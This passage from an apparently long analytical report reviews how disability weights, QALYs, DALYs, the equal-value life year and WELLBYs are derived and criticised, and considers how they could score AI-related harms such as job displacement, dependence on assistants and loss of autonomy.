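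Someone who chooses to prevent the deaths presumably thinks that 1,000 deaths are worse than 2,000 cases of the illness, which implies a weight below 0.5. Choosing to prevent the illness implies a weight above 0.5. The researchers used answers about 30 health states to estimate weights for those states, then fitted a line relating these weights to the states' positions from the paired comparisons. They used the line to convert all 220 positions into weights between 0 and 1.

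This anchoring is the weakest part of the method. The household surveys did not include the questions about programmes, so Salomon and colleagues could not tell whether people in different countries make similar trade-offs between illness and death. The European survey included them, but so many respondents seemed to answer at random that the researchers discarded the results and kept the anchor from the earlier web survey. *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands*, a later study, collected its own paired comparisons but also anchored them to the 2013 weights.

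There is therefore good evidence that people in very different places agree on which illnesses are worse than others, but much less evidence about how many cases of an illness are as bad as one death. A threshold that compared non-fatal harms with deaths would depend on the second kind of evidence.

The next table shows some of the 2013 weights. The last column shows how many years with the condition equal one lost year of life in the DALY.

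| Health state | Disability weight | 95% uncertainty interval | Years equal to one lost year of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild anxiety disorder | 0.030 | 0.018 to 0.046 | 33 |
| Mild depression | 0.145 | 0.099 to 0.209 | 6.9 |
| Blindness | 0.187 | 0.124 to 0.260 | 5.3 |
| Complete hearing loss | 0.215 | 0.144 to 0.307 | 4.7 |
| Moderate depression | 0.396 | 0.267 to 0.531 | 2.5 |
| Severe depression | 0.658 | 0.477 to 0.807 | 1.5 |
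| Acute schizophrenia | 0.778 | 0.606 to 0.900 | 1.3 |

Acute schizophrenia has the highest weight of all 235 states. The intervals are wide, so a year of severe depression could be equivalent to anywhere from a little under six months to nearly ten months of lost life. Later editions of the study still draw on the same surveys but cover more health states. *Global Burden of Disease Study 2021 (GBD 2021) Disability Weights*, from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), which coordinates the study, covers 440 states, including combinations of conditions.

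### Quality-adjusted life years

Health economists more often use the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, especially when a health system has to decide whether a treatment is worth its price. A QALY is one year of life multiplied by a score for its health-related quality. The scale runs in the opposite direction to disability weights, with 1 for full health and 0 for being dead:

QALYs = years of life × quality score

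Suppose a patient would live ten years at a score of 0.6 without treatment, and twelve years at 0.8 with it. The treatment raises the total from 6 to 9.6 QALYs, a gain of 3.6. The QALY and the DALY have similar arithmetic, but a QALY gained is not exactly equivalent to a DALY averted, because researchers obtain the scores in different ways and often ask about different things.

One common method is the time trade-off. A respondent imagines living for ten years with a condition and then dying. The interviewer asks how many years in full health would be equally good. Someone who answers seven has given the condition a score of 0.7.

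Another method, the standard gamble, uses risk instead of time. The respondent can either live with the condition for certain or take an imaginary treatment that restores full health with probability p and otherwise kills them at once. The interviewer varies p until the respondent finds the two options equally good. If they would accept at most a 10% risk of death, p is 0.9 and the condition scores 0.9.

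The same person can score the same condition differently on the two questions. Someone who hates gambling with their life might accept no more than a 5% risk of death (a score of 0.95) but give up two of ten years (a score of 0.8). The standard gamble partly measures their attitude to risk, and the time trade-off partly measures how much they care about the distant future. In both methods, respondents weigh the condition against a loss of their own life, whereas in a person trade-off they choose between groups of strangers. Neither method requires the condition to be an illness, so researchers could in principle use them to score a loss of freedom.

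Health systems have patients fill in a short questionnaire rather than running a new time trade-off for every treatment. Researchers convert the answers into a score using values that a sample of the public has already given. The best-known questionnaire, the EQ-5D, covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. A person with no problems in any of these areas scores 1.

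Both units require people's preferences to follow a fairly strict pattern. Ten years at a score of 0.5 must be worth exactly five healthy years, and twenty exactly ten. Hammitt (2017) points out in *Valuing Non-Fatal Risks* that real preferences often don't fit this pattern. Someone might tolerate severe pain for a month but find a tenth year of it unbearable. Money measures such as the value of a statistical life leave more room for such preferences. But Hammitt also sees a benefit in the stricter pattern, because it protects against mistakes and inconsistencies in people's answers.

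### States worse than death

Some people consider certain conditions worse than being dead, and a QALY score can be negative to allow for this. The ordinary time trade-off cannot produce a negative score, because no respondent can accept fewer than zero healthy years. One solution is to add healthy years before the condition begins. The respondent might compare ten healthy years followed by ten years with the condition against a shorter life in full health. If they think seven healthy years would be equally good, the ten years with the condition are worth minus three healthy years, which gives a score of −0.3.

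Under the original British values for the EQ-5D, the worst combination of answers scores −0.594. Moving someone from that state to full health for a year therefore gains nearly 1.6 QALYs, more than the 1 QALY gained by keeping a healthy person alive for a year.

Disability weights cannot exceed 1, because the function that converts survey results into weights only gives numbers between 0 and 1, whatever people answer. The combined weight for a person with several conditions cannot exceed 1 either, because the study multiplies the fractions of full health that each condition leaves. Someone with blindness and severe depression has 0.813 × 0.342, or 0.278, of full health, so their combined weight is 0.722. Adding the two weights would give 0.845.

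This limit could matter a great deal for the worst non-fatal catastrophes. If 1,000 people spent ten years under control so complete and cruel that they would rather be dead, with an average quality score of −0.5, each would lose 1.5 healthy years per year on the QALY scale, or 15,000 in total across the group. A scale that stops at 1 could record at most 10,000. On that scale, killing these people painlessly at the start could never count as better for them. Some people will see this as an advantage, because a scale that allows scores below zero can make a death look like an improvement. A regulator has to choose between these views when adopting a scale.

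### Age weighting and discounting

The original version of the DALY contained two other value judgments, which the study's designers later removed. One gave different weights to years lived at different ages. A year of healthy life counted as about 1.5 years at age 25, but only about 0.7 at age 5 or 70. The main justification was that children and old people depend on young adults, so a young adult's illness also harms others. Critics replied that a year of life should count equally no matter who lives it.

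The second judgment was a discount rate of 3% a year, which gave future health less value than present health. Economists already discounted costs at similar rates. They also worried that, without a discount, a health ministry could always justify investing its money to save more lives later, and so never treat anyone.

Discounting gives death less weight relative to a short illness, because many of the years lost to a death are far in the future, while the illness happens now. At a 3% annual discount rate, the loss of 50 years of life counts as about 26 years. In the earlier example, the six-month illness still counts as almost 2,000 years, but the 40 deaths now count as about 1,040. It would take about 77 deaths, rather than 40, to equal the illness.

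The 2010 edition dropped both age weighting and discounting. Anyone measuring a permanent loss, such as a society's loss of control over its own government, would also have to decide whether to discount future harm. Suppose the harm were equivalent to losing 100,000 healthy years of life every year. With a 3% annual discount, the total could never exceed about 3.3 million years. Without discounting, it would keep growing for as long as people were alive to be affected, and could eventually exceed the harm from almost any number of deaths today.

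### Health and welfare

The DALY measures loss of health, which is narrower than loss of welfare because welfare includes everything that makes a person's life go well, such as friendship, income and freedom. The 1996 weights did not clearly separate the two, but Salomon and colleagues deliberately asked about health. Their interviewers introduced the comparisons by explaining that a person's health can limit "how well parts of his body or mind work".

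The researchers chose to measure loss of health rather than loss of welfare partly because many constitutions and treaties give health a special status. They also expected judgments about health to vary less between societies. Losing a leg reduces a person's health by a similar amount everywhere, but it reduces their welfare more in a country without disability insurance.

The consequences are clearest for infertility, whose weight in the study fell from 0.18 to about 0.01 in 2012. In the 2013 edition, being unable to have a first child had a weight of 0.008, less than half that of stress incontinence (leaking urine when coughing or laughing). Many people who badly want children would surely accept stress incontinence to have them. But survey respondents judged who was healthier, and an infertile person may have an otherwise healthy body. The weight therefore leaves out the loss of purpose,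 which is most of the harm infertility does to someone who had planned their life around a family.

DALYs include a loss of freedom or purpose only if it makes the person ill. A healthy political prisoner therefore adds nothing to the total, and neither would someone who had handed all their decisions to a chatbot and felt perfectly well.

Disability-adjusted life years would sometimes capture something close to a loss of purpose. *Problematic features of episode-based definitions of depression* records that the survey's description of mild depression included a person who "has lost interest in usual activities". Suppose that AI displaces a million translators, and that 100,000 of them have a year of moderate depression because of it. At a weight of 0.396, they lose 39,600 healthy years, the same total as 792 deaths that each take away 50 years. A developer or regulator could make this calculation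 today with existing weights if they had a reliable estimate of the number of extra cases. The other 900,000 translators would add nothing to the total, even if most of them felt that their working lives had been wasted.

Extending the DALY to cover harms such as losing an occupation or letting somebody else make one's decisions would mean asking about welfare, and the answers might be less consistent. Salomon and colleagues suggest that their respondents agreed so closely partly because the questions were about health. People in different countries may agree that a blind person is less healthy than someone with a mild cough, but disagree much more about how bad these other harms are.

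## Are disability weights valid and fair?

Disability weights have had critics since the first full set appeared in 1996. Some doubt that the surveys behind them measure anything stable. Others object to healthy people scoring the lives of disabled people, or to what happens to disabled patients when a health system acts on the scores. A weight for lost autonomy or purpose would face the same objections.

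### What the person trade-off made people accept

A panel of only ten health experts produced the 1996 weights, according to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*. Arnesen and Nord (1999) argued in *The value of DALY life* that the panel's method forced its members to devalue disabled people's lives.

The panel answered two questions using the person trade-off method, one about curing a condition and one about extending lives, and the rules required both answers to produce the same weight. Blindness had a weight of 0.60 in the older set. That weight implies that an extra year of life for 2,500 blind people is worth as much as an extra year for 1,000 sighted people, according to a University of Pittsburgh lecture on the dispute.

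Suppose a panel member thinks a year of life is worth the same to a blind person as to anyone else. They would answer the life-extension question by treating 1,000 blind people as equivalent to 1,000 sighted people, which implies a weight of 0 for blindness. To be consistent, they must use the same weight in the question about cures, which implies that restoring people's sight has no value. Hardly anyone believes that, but the panel member can avoid it only by changing their first answer and saying that blind people's lives are worth less.

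Marie-Louise Essink-Bot and colleagues, who ran a European project on disability weights, replied that the weights only describe how severe conditions are. They said that without weights, preventing or curing a disability would bring no measurable benefit, and that this would really discriminate against disabled people. But they agreed that the two questions need not produce the same number. Arnesen and Nord answered that they were criticizing the method, not anyone's intentions. They also quoted a 1997 defence of the DALY, which reported that people prefer, "after appropriate deliberation, to extend the life of healthy individuals".

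Arnesen and Nord have little evidence about how respondents felt. They surveyed eleven fellow participants at a workshop in Rotterdam, leaving out Essink-Bot's team because it had organized the sessions. Their logical point doesn't depend on the survey, though, and the designers of the Global Burden of Disease study later abandoned the method. Respondents to the paired comparisons that replaced it don't choose whose life to extend, but the new weights still imply a trade-off. At the 2013 weight of 0.187 for blindness, extending the lives of 1,000 sighted people by a year averts as many DALYs as doing the same for about 1,230 blind people, although no respondent agreed to that exchange.

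### Do different countries give the same weights?

The case for the newer weights rests largely on the high correlations that Salomon and colleagues found between each survey's results and the combined results. These correlations slightly overstate the agreement because the combined results include each survey's own answers. The direct comparison between the Tanzanian and web samples avoids that problem, and its correlation was almost as high.

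*Global, regional, and national incidence, prevalence, and years lived with disability*, which reports the study's 2015 edition, found that the weights did not vary systematically with education, income or any other variable. It added that the study would keep a single set of weights for global comparisons even if they did, although individual countries might use their own. Nord (2013), in *Disability weights in the Global Burden of Disease 2010*, called the claim of international agreement "clearly overstated" and expected that countries would need to adjust the weights considerably.

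National surveys since then suggest that countries agree fairly well on how conditions rank in severity but much less well on the weights themselves. In *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?*, Nomura, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021) asked 37,318 people in Japan almost the same questions. The Japanese weights had a correlation of 0.88 with the global ones, but 55 of the 226 comparable conditions differed by more than a factor of two. The correlation doesn't reveal these differences because it compares only rank order, so it would be 1 even if every weight in one country were double the weight in another.

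*Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* found the same pattern in a Dutch survey. The Dutch weights correlated at 0.942 with those from the earlier four-country European survey, yet for 76 of the 140 shared conditions they fell outside the European uncertainty intervals. The next table compares some of the weights.

| Health state | Global weight (2013) | Japan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
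| Toe amputation | 0.006 | 0.080 | 0.018 |
| Blindness | 0.187 | 0.427 | 0.145 |
| Complete hearing loss | 0.215 | 0.300 | 0.232 |
| Mild depression | 0.145 | 0.060 | 0.153 |
| Severe depression | 0.658 | 0.533 | 0.537 |
| Acute schizophrenia | 0.778 | 0.575 | 0.341 |

India is the outlier. *Disability Weights Estimates From India in 2018* reports a correlation of 0.104 between Indian and global weights, although the weights from the two Indian states in the survey had a correlation of 0.82 with each other. The comparison covers only about a dozen broad conditions, such as stroke and anaemia, which the global study divides into grades of severity, so mismatched categories may explain part of the gap. Even so, the low correlation is hard to reconcile with a single scale that everyone shares.

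Some of the differences are probably mistakes. The Japanese weight was 0.424 for a moderate infection but only 0.242 for a severe one, and the Dutch weight for severe dementia was slightly lower than for moderate dementia. Respondents presumably misread the short descriptions. Salomon and colleagues acknowledge that brief descriptions can also make countries look more alike than they are, by leaving out details that people in different places would judge differently.

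But other differences follow a pattern. Japanese responses generally produced higher weights than the global ones for injuries, blindness and deafness, and lower weights for mental illness and drug use. The choice of weights therefore affects any estimate of the psychological harm from AI. If 100,000 people have mild depression for a year, they lose 14,500 healthy years using the global weight and 6,000 using the Japanese one.

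Nord's main objection may explain part of the pattern. He argues that "health" has no clear meaning as a single quantity, and that the word biases people towards conditions they associate with being ill. A man who has lost a thumb isn't ill, so some respondents may call him perfectly healthy while others count the missing thumb. The global weight for a lost thumb is 0.011 and the Japanese weight is 0.093. Salomon and colleagues themselves suspect that asking about health instead of welfare helped to reduce the weight for blindness from 0.60 to about 0.20. The wording of the question may therefore affect the weights as much as the country where it is asked.

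The Dutch researchers also included some conditions that are barely illnesses. Loneliness had a weight of 0.028, less than half that of fatigue, while severe burnout had a weight of 0.277. These results show that people can compare such states with diseases. But a lonely person may have nothing physically wrong, so a question about health probably misses most of the harm, as with infertility.

The link to death is still the least certain part of the scale. When Nomura and colleagues asked people to choose between preventing deaths and preventing illnesses, about half chose the illnesses, however severe they were. The researchers did not use these answers and took the anchor from the global study instead. In *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea*, Ock, Ahn and colleagues (2016) tried to avoid the problem by including "being dead" among the health states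 people compared. This method is much simpler, but it requires respondents to treat death as an extreme form of poor health, which Nord considers another likely source of bias.

An error of a factor of two or three in a disability weight could easily change a health ministry's choice between two similar programmes. It would matter less for an AI risk threshold, where the probability of a catastrophe may be uncertain by a factor of a hundred. An error in the anchor is more serious, because it makes every non-fatal harm look too large or too small compared with deaths.

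### The disability paradox

Most people in these surveys judge conditions they have never had. In 1999, Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger reported on interviews with 153 disabled people. About 54% of those with moderate or serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. Albrecht and Devlieger called this the disability paradox, because outsiders tend to assume such lives are bad. The study was small, and people who agree to long interviews may be doing better than those who refuse.

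Later research with better methods found the same gap. In 2005, the psychologist Jason Riis and colleagues prompted 49 kidney patients on dialysis and 49 healthy people to record their moods on handheld computers for a week. The patients' moods were about as good as the healthy group's, although the healthy people had expected life on dialysis to be much worse.

The gap between disabled people's ratings and outsiders' ratings has three common explanations, each with different consequences for the weights. If people adapt, by learning new skills or finding new things to enjoy, the condition does less harm than outsiders think, at least after the first months. If outsiders misjudge what the condition is like, perhaps because they picture the day of the accident instead of an ordinary day five years later, their scores are wrong even for people who never adapt. If disabled people use the scale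 differently, part of the gap doesn't reflect a real difference in how good their lives are. For example, someone who has spent a year in hospital might rate a day seven out of ten when they would once have rated it five.

People do change how they use a scale. In another study from 2005, Peter Ubel and colleagues found that older people rated their health lower when the top of the scale was defined as perfect health for a 20-year-old, which suggests that many had been comparing themselves with people their own age. Such changes probably don't fully explain the dialysis patients' answers, because someone recording their mood at a particular moment has less room to change the standard than someone judging their whole life.

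Studies that follow the same people over time suggest that people adapt to disability, but not completely. Richard Lucas (2007) used large German and British surveys that began before some participants became disabled. Those participants' life satisfaction fell by 0.4 to 1.27 standard deviations and recovered little over the following years. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee (2008), also using British data, estimated that people recovered 30% to 50% of the initial loss, depending on how severe the disability was. The evidence suggests that outsiders exaggerate the loss, but that a new disability usually makes people less satisfied with their lives for a long time. These averages combine many conditions, so some people may adapt completely.

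### Whose judgment should count?

One response is to ask the people who have the condition. *Valuing health directly* criticizes NICE, which decides which treatments the English health service should fund, for relying on the public's hypothetical preferences. The article argues that these often bear little relation to what patients experience. Gabbe, Lyons and colleagues (2016), in *Disability weights based on patient-reported data from a multinational injury cohort*, based weights for injuries on questionnaires from 29,770 injured people. The patients described their own health using the EQ-5D, but the weights may still have depended on the public's judgments of how bad those health states were.

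Salomon and colleagues mention two problems with relying on patients to set disability weights. Patients know their own condition well but can't compare it with two hundred others, and those who have adapted may understate how much health they have lost. There is also a democratic argument for asking the public, since the weights guide public decisions.

Asking people who have experienced both states doesn't settle the matter either. In 2006, Dylan Smith and colleagues compared people who had a colostomy (an opening in the abdomen that drains the bowel into a bag) with people whose colostomy had been reversed. The former patients rated life with a colostomy lower than the current patients did. The former patients may have remembered it as worse than it was, or the current patients may have viewed it more favorably because they had to live with it.

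The choice of respondents may affect the ranking of conditions less than the size of the health loss assigned to each. In the Dutch survey, results from people with and without a chronic illness correlated at 0.98. But the respondents were comparing imaginary patients, and few would have had the conditions they were comparing.

Weighting dependence on AI would raise the same problem. People who have never used an assistant for personal decisions might imagine something close to slavery. Heavy users might report that they feel fine, either because they are fine or because they have forgotten what deciding for themselves was like. A sensible survey would include both groups and people who had stopped using the assistant. It would publish each group's answers separately, because averaging them would hide the disagreement that a regulator most needs to see.

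Whether adaptation cancels a harm depends on the kind of harm. A displaced translator who comes to love teaching has recovered from a loss of purpose. But a person can get used to a loss of autonomy without regaining any of the ability they lost, and measures of contentment would miss this. Harm to dignity can also persist, as when a woman stops feeling humiliated by a fake image but strangers still treat her as less than an equal.

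When people do adapt to a harm, its weight should fall over time. Suppose that losing an occupation has a weight of 0.4 in the first year, 0.25 in the second and 0.1 in each of the next eight, for a total of 1.45 years over the decade. A survey respondent who thought only about the first year and applied 0.4 throughout would get 4 years, nearly three times as much.

### Double jeopardy

Even an accurate weight could lead to unfair decisions. In *Disability-Adjusted Life Years*, Anand and Hanson (1997) accused the DALY's supporters of confusing measuring the burden of disease with deciding how to allocate resources. The two tasks need different information, since two patients might lose the same number of healthy years to an illness while only one of them could afford private treatment. Anand and Hanson concluded that it is inequitable to allocate resources by minimizing total DALYs. They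 also rejected age weighting and discounting, which the Global Burden of Disease study later dropped.

The philosopher John Harris made the best-known version of the complaint in 1987, when he argued that the QALY exposes disabled people to "double jeopardy". They have already been unlucky once, and that misfortune causes a second if a health system gives them lower priority for life-saving treatment because their extra years would score less.

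The DALY counts a lost year of life as one full year whoever loses it, but discrimination still appears when someone calculates the benefit of saving a life. Esposito and Hassoun imagine two 60-year-olds who need treatment when there are resources for only one. One has a disability with a weight of 0.6 and has had a heart attack, while the other was completely healthy until a stroke.

Suppose that in such a case each patient would live another 20 years with treatment. Without it, the first patient, who has a disability weighted at 0.6, would die, and the second would be left by the stroke with a disability weighted at 0.5. Saving the first patient's life averts 20 × (1 − 0.6), or 8 DALYs. Treating the stroke averts 20 × 0.5, or 10 DALYs. A hospital that minimized DALYs would therefore treat the stroke and let the first patient die, even though the stroke would cause a milder disability than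 the first patient already has.

Peter Singer and colleagues defended the QALY in 1995 with a thought experiment in which people choose a rule for the health system without knowing whether they will be disabled. They argued that a self-interested person would want the system to save the lives with the best prospects, because they would want a longer and healthier life for themselves. The argument has some force, but it is also reasonable to want protection against being abandoned in an emergency, even if that somewhat lowers the average outcome. And a person's willingness to give up three of their own ten years to walk again doesn't show whether ten years of life for a stranger who cannot walk are worth only seven of somebody else's.

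Defenders of the DALY can also answer, as Essink-Bot and colleagues did, that it measures the severity of ill health, not the worth of people. This is a good defence when DALYs are used only to report how much illness a country has, because reporting denies nobody treatment. It is much less convincing when a hospital or ministry uses the same numbers to decide whom to save.

In *The Minority Body* (2016), Elizabeth Barnes argues that physical disability is a difference, somewhat like being gay, that can bring real hardships but does not by itself make a person worse off overall. Much of the hardship comes from how society treats disabled people. She takes disabled people's positive accounts of their own lives as serious evidence and objects to dismissing them as the product of adaptation.

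Critics say that if disability were only a difference, there would be nothing wrong with causing it. Barnes replies that it is wrong to change someone's body without their consent even if they would end up no worse off, and that the change itself is often painful and difficult. That answers the objection for adults, but it is less clear how it applies to someone disabled from birth. The drop in satisfaction in Lucas's surveys gives some reason to doubt that acquired disabilities are neutral, though the surveys can't show how much of that drop would remain in a fairer society.

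Supporters of the DALY could accept Barnes's view of welfare and still give deafness a weight, because they say they are measuring health. But then it is hard to see why anyone should weigh that health loss against deaths. People usually care about deaths because of the lives the victims would have lived. If a disability weight doesn't measure how well a life goes, adding it to lost years is a convention that needs its own justification.

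### QALYs in American law

These arguments have influenced American law more than the statistical objections have. In 1992, the federal government rejected Oregon's plan to rank treatments for its Medicaid programme, partly because the ranking used the public's views of life with a disability. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created a research institute and barred it from using a cost per QALY as a threshold for deciding which care is cost-effective. The Act also barred Medicare from using such a threshold to decide what to cover. Both bans apply to similar measures that discount the value of a life because of disability.

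In 2019, a report by the National Council on Disability, an independent federal agency, found QALYs discriminatory and urged Congress to prohibit their use in Medicare and Medicaid. In 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which prohibits disability discrimination by organizations that receive federal money. One provision bars hospitals, state agencies and other recipients from denying or limiting care based on any measure that discounts the value of extending a disabled person's life. That provision does not name QALYs, and researchers may still calculate them.

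Seventeen states challenged the rule in 2024. By 2026 the case had narrowed to a different part of the rule, the requirement that states serve disabled people in the community where appropriate instead of in institutions. The federal government then stopped defending that part. In September 2026, the department and the five remaining states filed a *Corrected Joint Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026). The provisions they asked the court to strike down did not include the section on measures of value.

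The judge granted the motion on 23 September, according to DREDF, a disability rights organization, and the order left the rest of the rule in force. The court dismissed the states' other claims without prejudice, so the states could refile them.

American law restricts the use of quality-of-life scores in health care, where a particular person can lose treatment because of a low score. The Department of Transportation still uses such scores to value injuries as fractions of a death. The restrictions do not apply to a threshold in an AI company's safety framework, but a company that counted disabled people's deaths as smaller losses could expect the same objection.

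### Equal value of life years gained

In 2018, the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American nonprofit that assesses whether drugs are worth their prices, introduced an alternative to the QALY called the equal value of life years gained (evLYG). It treats improvements in quality of life as the QALY does, but gives each added year of life the same score for everyone, about 0.85, which is roughly the average for the American population.

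Suppose a drug extends two patients' lives by four years each. One has a lifelong disability and a quality score of 0.5, and the other has a score of 0.85. The drug gains 2 QALYs for the disabled patient (4 × 0.5) and 3.4 for the other (4 × 0.85). If the drug costs $300,000 per patient, each QALY costs $150,000 for the disabled patient and about $88,000 for the other. An insurer with a limit of $100,000 per QALY would pay only for the second patient. Measured in evLYGs, the added years count at 0.85 for both patients, so each gains 3.4 and the insurer would treat them alike.

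The next table shows how the two measures score different treatments for the disabled patient.

| Effect of the treatment | QALYs gained | evLYGs gained |
|---|---|---|
| Four more years, at a score of 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Four more years, at a score of 0.8 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| No more years, but the first ten rise from 0.5 to 0.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The evLYG is the same in the first two rows, even though almost any patient would prefer the four better years. The institute therefore reports QALYs as well.

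The totals can also depend on the order in which treatments arrive. If one drug gives a patient four more years at 0.5, those years count as 3.4. If a later drug raises them to 0.85, it adds 4 × 0.35, or 1.4, for a total of 4.8. A single drug that gave the same four years at 0.85 would score only 3.4, although the result is identical.

The 1996 panel ran into the same conflict. Most people believe that a disabled person's life is worth just as much as anyone else's, and also that curing a disability is worth something. A scale that simply adds everything up cannot fit both beliefs. The evLYG fits both by giving up some consistency, which seems reasonable when the alternative is to give disabled people lower priority for life-saving care.

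### Scoring people who live with a loss

A common scale for AI harms could copy this solution. Suppose a survey gives a severe loss of autonomy a weight of 0.3, and an accident kills 1,000 people who already live with that loss and would otherwise have lived another 40 years. If the scale applies the weight to their lost years, the loss is 28,000 years (1,000 × 40 × 0.7). Under an equal-value rule it is 40,000, the same as for anyone else. Without such a rule, each AI system that weakened people's autonomy would slightly reduce the harm counted if a later system killed them.

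The rule protects people from having their deaths discounted, but they might still find the weight itself insulting. Many people with intellectual disabilities make important decisions with help from relatives or support workers, and some people who can't speak use software to express themselves. If a survey described the harm as "depends on others to make decisions", its results would apply to them too. They could fairly object that a regulator had scored their lives as 30% of the way to death in order to set AI risk thresholds.

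Barnes's reply about causing disability suggests that the survey could better describe the harm as a change that the person did not choose. A threshold needs to measure how bad it is to take away an ability that a person had and wanted to keep, which doesn't require any view about the lives of people who never had it. The result would be narrower, because a weight for losing autonomy cannot simply be applied to children who grow up without developing it.

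## Can life-satisfaction scores measure a loss of purpose?

The people whose answers determine disability weights mostly judge losses they have never suffered. Another approach is to ask people how satisfied they are with their own lives and see how their answers change after a loss. Respondents then don't have to imagine being unemployed, and nobody has to decide whether losing an occupation is a health problem. The DALY total left out most of the displaced translators because it counts only health problems.

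The usual unit for changes in life satisfaction is the wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, which is a change of one point on a 0 to 10 scale for one person for one year. Someone who drops from 7 to 6 for three years loses three WELLBYs. Thirty people who each drop by a tenth of a point for a year together lose the same amount.

### The official price of a WELLBY

Since 2011, Britain's Office for National Statistics has asked a large sample of people, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) explains how officials can use the answers when comparing a policy's costs and benefits. It values one WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000.

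The lower figure comes from the QALY, which the Treasury values at £70,158 in the same prices. People with no health problems have an average life satisfaction of about 8, and the Treasury assumes that a score of 1 is as bad as being dead. One QALY is therefore equivalent to seven points, which makes each point worth £70,158 ÷ 7, or £10,023.

The higher figure comes from research on how much satisfaction rises with income. An extra £1,000 matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, so the researchers used the logarithm of income, which treats equal percentage rises as equally valuable. They estimated a coefficient of 1.96 points, and dividing average earnings of £30,673 by that gives £15,649. The Treasury rounds both results and takes the midpoint.

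This compromise leaves the official figures slightly inconsistent. Seven WELLBYs at £13,000 each come to £91,000, but a QALY is still valued at £70,158. A loss of wellbeing therefore looks about 30% larger relative to a death if officials compare the two in pounds than if they convert seven WELLBYs into one QALY.

The fixed price also suits small changes better than catastrophes. For changes of more than about half a point, HM Treasury suggests a further check, which for a loss is:

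compensation = income × (e^(points lost ÷ 1.96) − 1)

At average earnings, a person who lost three points of life satisfaction for a year would need about £111,000 in compensation, whereas the fixed price gives £39,000. The Treasury treats such results as the high end of a range.

The 2021 value still applies. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), the main manual for judging public spending, kept the WELLBY in its February update and refers readers to the earlier guidance for its monetary value. In June, an MP asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she planned to update that guidance. She announced no revision, according to *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026) in Hansard, the parliamentary record.

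### The unemployed of Marienthal

Unemployment is the best-studied loss of role and purpose. In 1933, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel published a study of Marienthal, a small town near Vienna where most people had lost their jobs when the textile factory closed during the Great Depression. The team kept records on all 478 families. Their other material included library and shop records, diaries, notes of conversations, and questions about how people spent their time and money.

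The psychologist Oscar Oeser later summarized the findings. Of 100 men, 88 carried no watch, and people were late even for meals. Few read newspapers or books, and the political and debating clubs disappeared. Children asked for very little at Christmas and often began their requests with "If I could wish". The researchers classed families as unbroken, resigned or broken.

*Resiliency or Resignation* (Clavey, 2019) argues that later readers have largely overlooked the study's political background in Austrian Marxism. A more serious problem for measurement is that the town was very poor and people's health worsened as their incomes fell, so some of the apathy may have come from hunger. Valuing a loss of purpose among workers whose wages the government replaces requires separating the effect of losing work from the effect of losing money.

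### Losing work without losing money

Winkelmann and Winkelmann (1998), in *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?*, tried to do this with a yearly German survey of the same people. They used 20,944 answers from West German men aged 20 to 64, collected between 1984 and 1989. They could compare each man's answers across years, so a gloomy temperament would not distort the result as long as it stayed the same.

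Men who went from a job to unemployment lost 1.19 points of life satisfaction on average, and men who found work again gained 1.12. Those who were unemployed for a second consecutive year showed no recovery. Life satisfaction fell by 1.40 points among men who lost their jobs involuntarily and by 0.89 among those who left voluntarily, although that difference could be due to chance. The large fall after involuntary job loss makes it less likely that dissatisfaction caused the unemployment.

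To separate the effect of lost income from unemployment's other effects, Winkelmann and Winkelmann modelled the chance that a man reported above-average satisfaction. With household income held constant, unemployment had an effect of −0.96 on the model's scale, while halving income had an effect of about −0.07. In an earlier version of the paper, *Unemployment*, they attributed 85% to 93% of the total loss of wellbeing to causes other than money.

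HM Treasury uses a smaller British estimate of 0.46 points, worth £5,980 a year. This estimate controls for income and health, whereas the German fall of 1.19 includes everything that changed when a man lost his job. The Treasury also reports that people do not adapt to unemployment while it lasts, but many people who become disabled regain some of their life satisfaction. A modeller can therefore reasonably apply the same loss to every year of unemployment.

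Experiments give better evidence that work itself improves wellbeing. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Hussam, Kelley and colleagues randomly divided 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh into three groups. One group did paid survey work for about three days a week over eight weeks. Another received the same weekly amount for answering a short survey, and the third received a small fee. Work improved mental health four times as much as the cash alone. At the end, 69% of the workers were willing to work another week without pay.

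Hussam and colleagues found little evidence that the benefit of work came from having company or serving the community, but workers felt more valuable to their families. Part of what people lose with a job may therefore be the sense that their family needs them, which a hobby might not replace.

Another experiment took place in Marienthal itself from 2020 to 2024, when the Austrian employment service offered a job to every long-term unemployed person in the municipality that now includes the town. Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, randomly chose who would start first and who four months later. The first cohort had only 62 people, but those in work reported large gains in daily structure, social contact, recognition and a sense of collective purpose. Comparisons with unemployed people in similar towns suggest that the gains largely lasted. However, the participants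 also earned more, so this experiment, unlike the one in Bangladesh, cannot separate the effects of work from those of money.

### From unemployment to a lost occupation

If a million translators were unemployed for a year, the British estimate implies a loss of 460,000 WELLBYs, or about 66,000 QALYs at seven WELLBYs per QALY. Counting only an assumed 100,000 cases of depression gave a loss of 39,600 healthy years. QALYs and healthy years are not equivalent, but life-satisfaction scores do capture some loss among people who don't become ill.

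The estimate could still be too high or too low for AI. Winkelmann and Winkelmann found that being outside the labour force had no measurable effect on men aged 50 or over, many of whom had presumably retired early, but a large one on men aged 30 to 49. If AI did most people's jobs, society might come to treat displaced workers more like pensioners than like the unemployed, and they might suffer less. But they might suffer more if their whole occupation has gone, as a translator's might, because they can't hope to return to work they know, as most unemployed people can.

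Many displaced translators would also find other jobs, or keep a worse version of their old one. HM Treasury cites European estimates that workers with a lot of autonomy are about 0.23 points more satisfied than others, and those with varied work about 0.25 points. It has less confidence in these figures than in those for unemployment, because more satisfied people may simply get better jobs. But a translator who now spends the day correcting machine output could lose both autonomy and variety without appearing in unemployment statistics.

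### Is it worthwhile?

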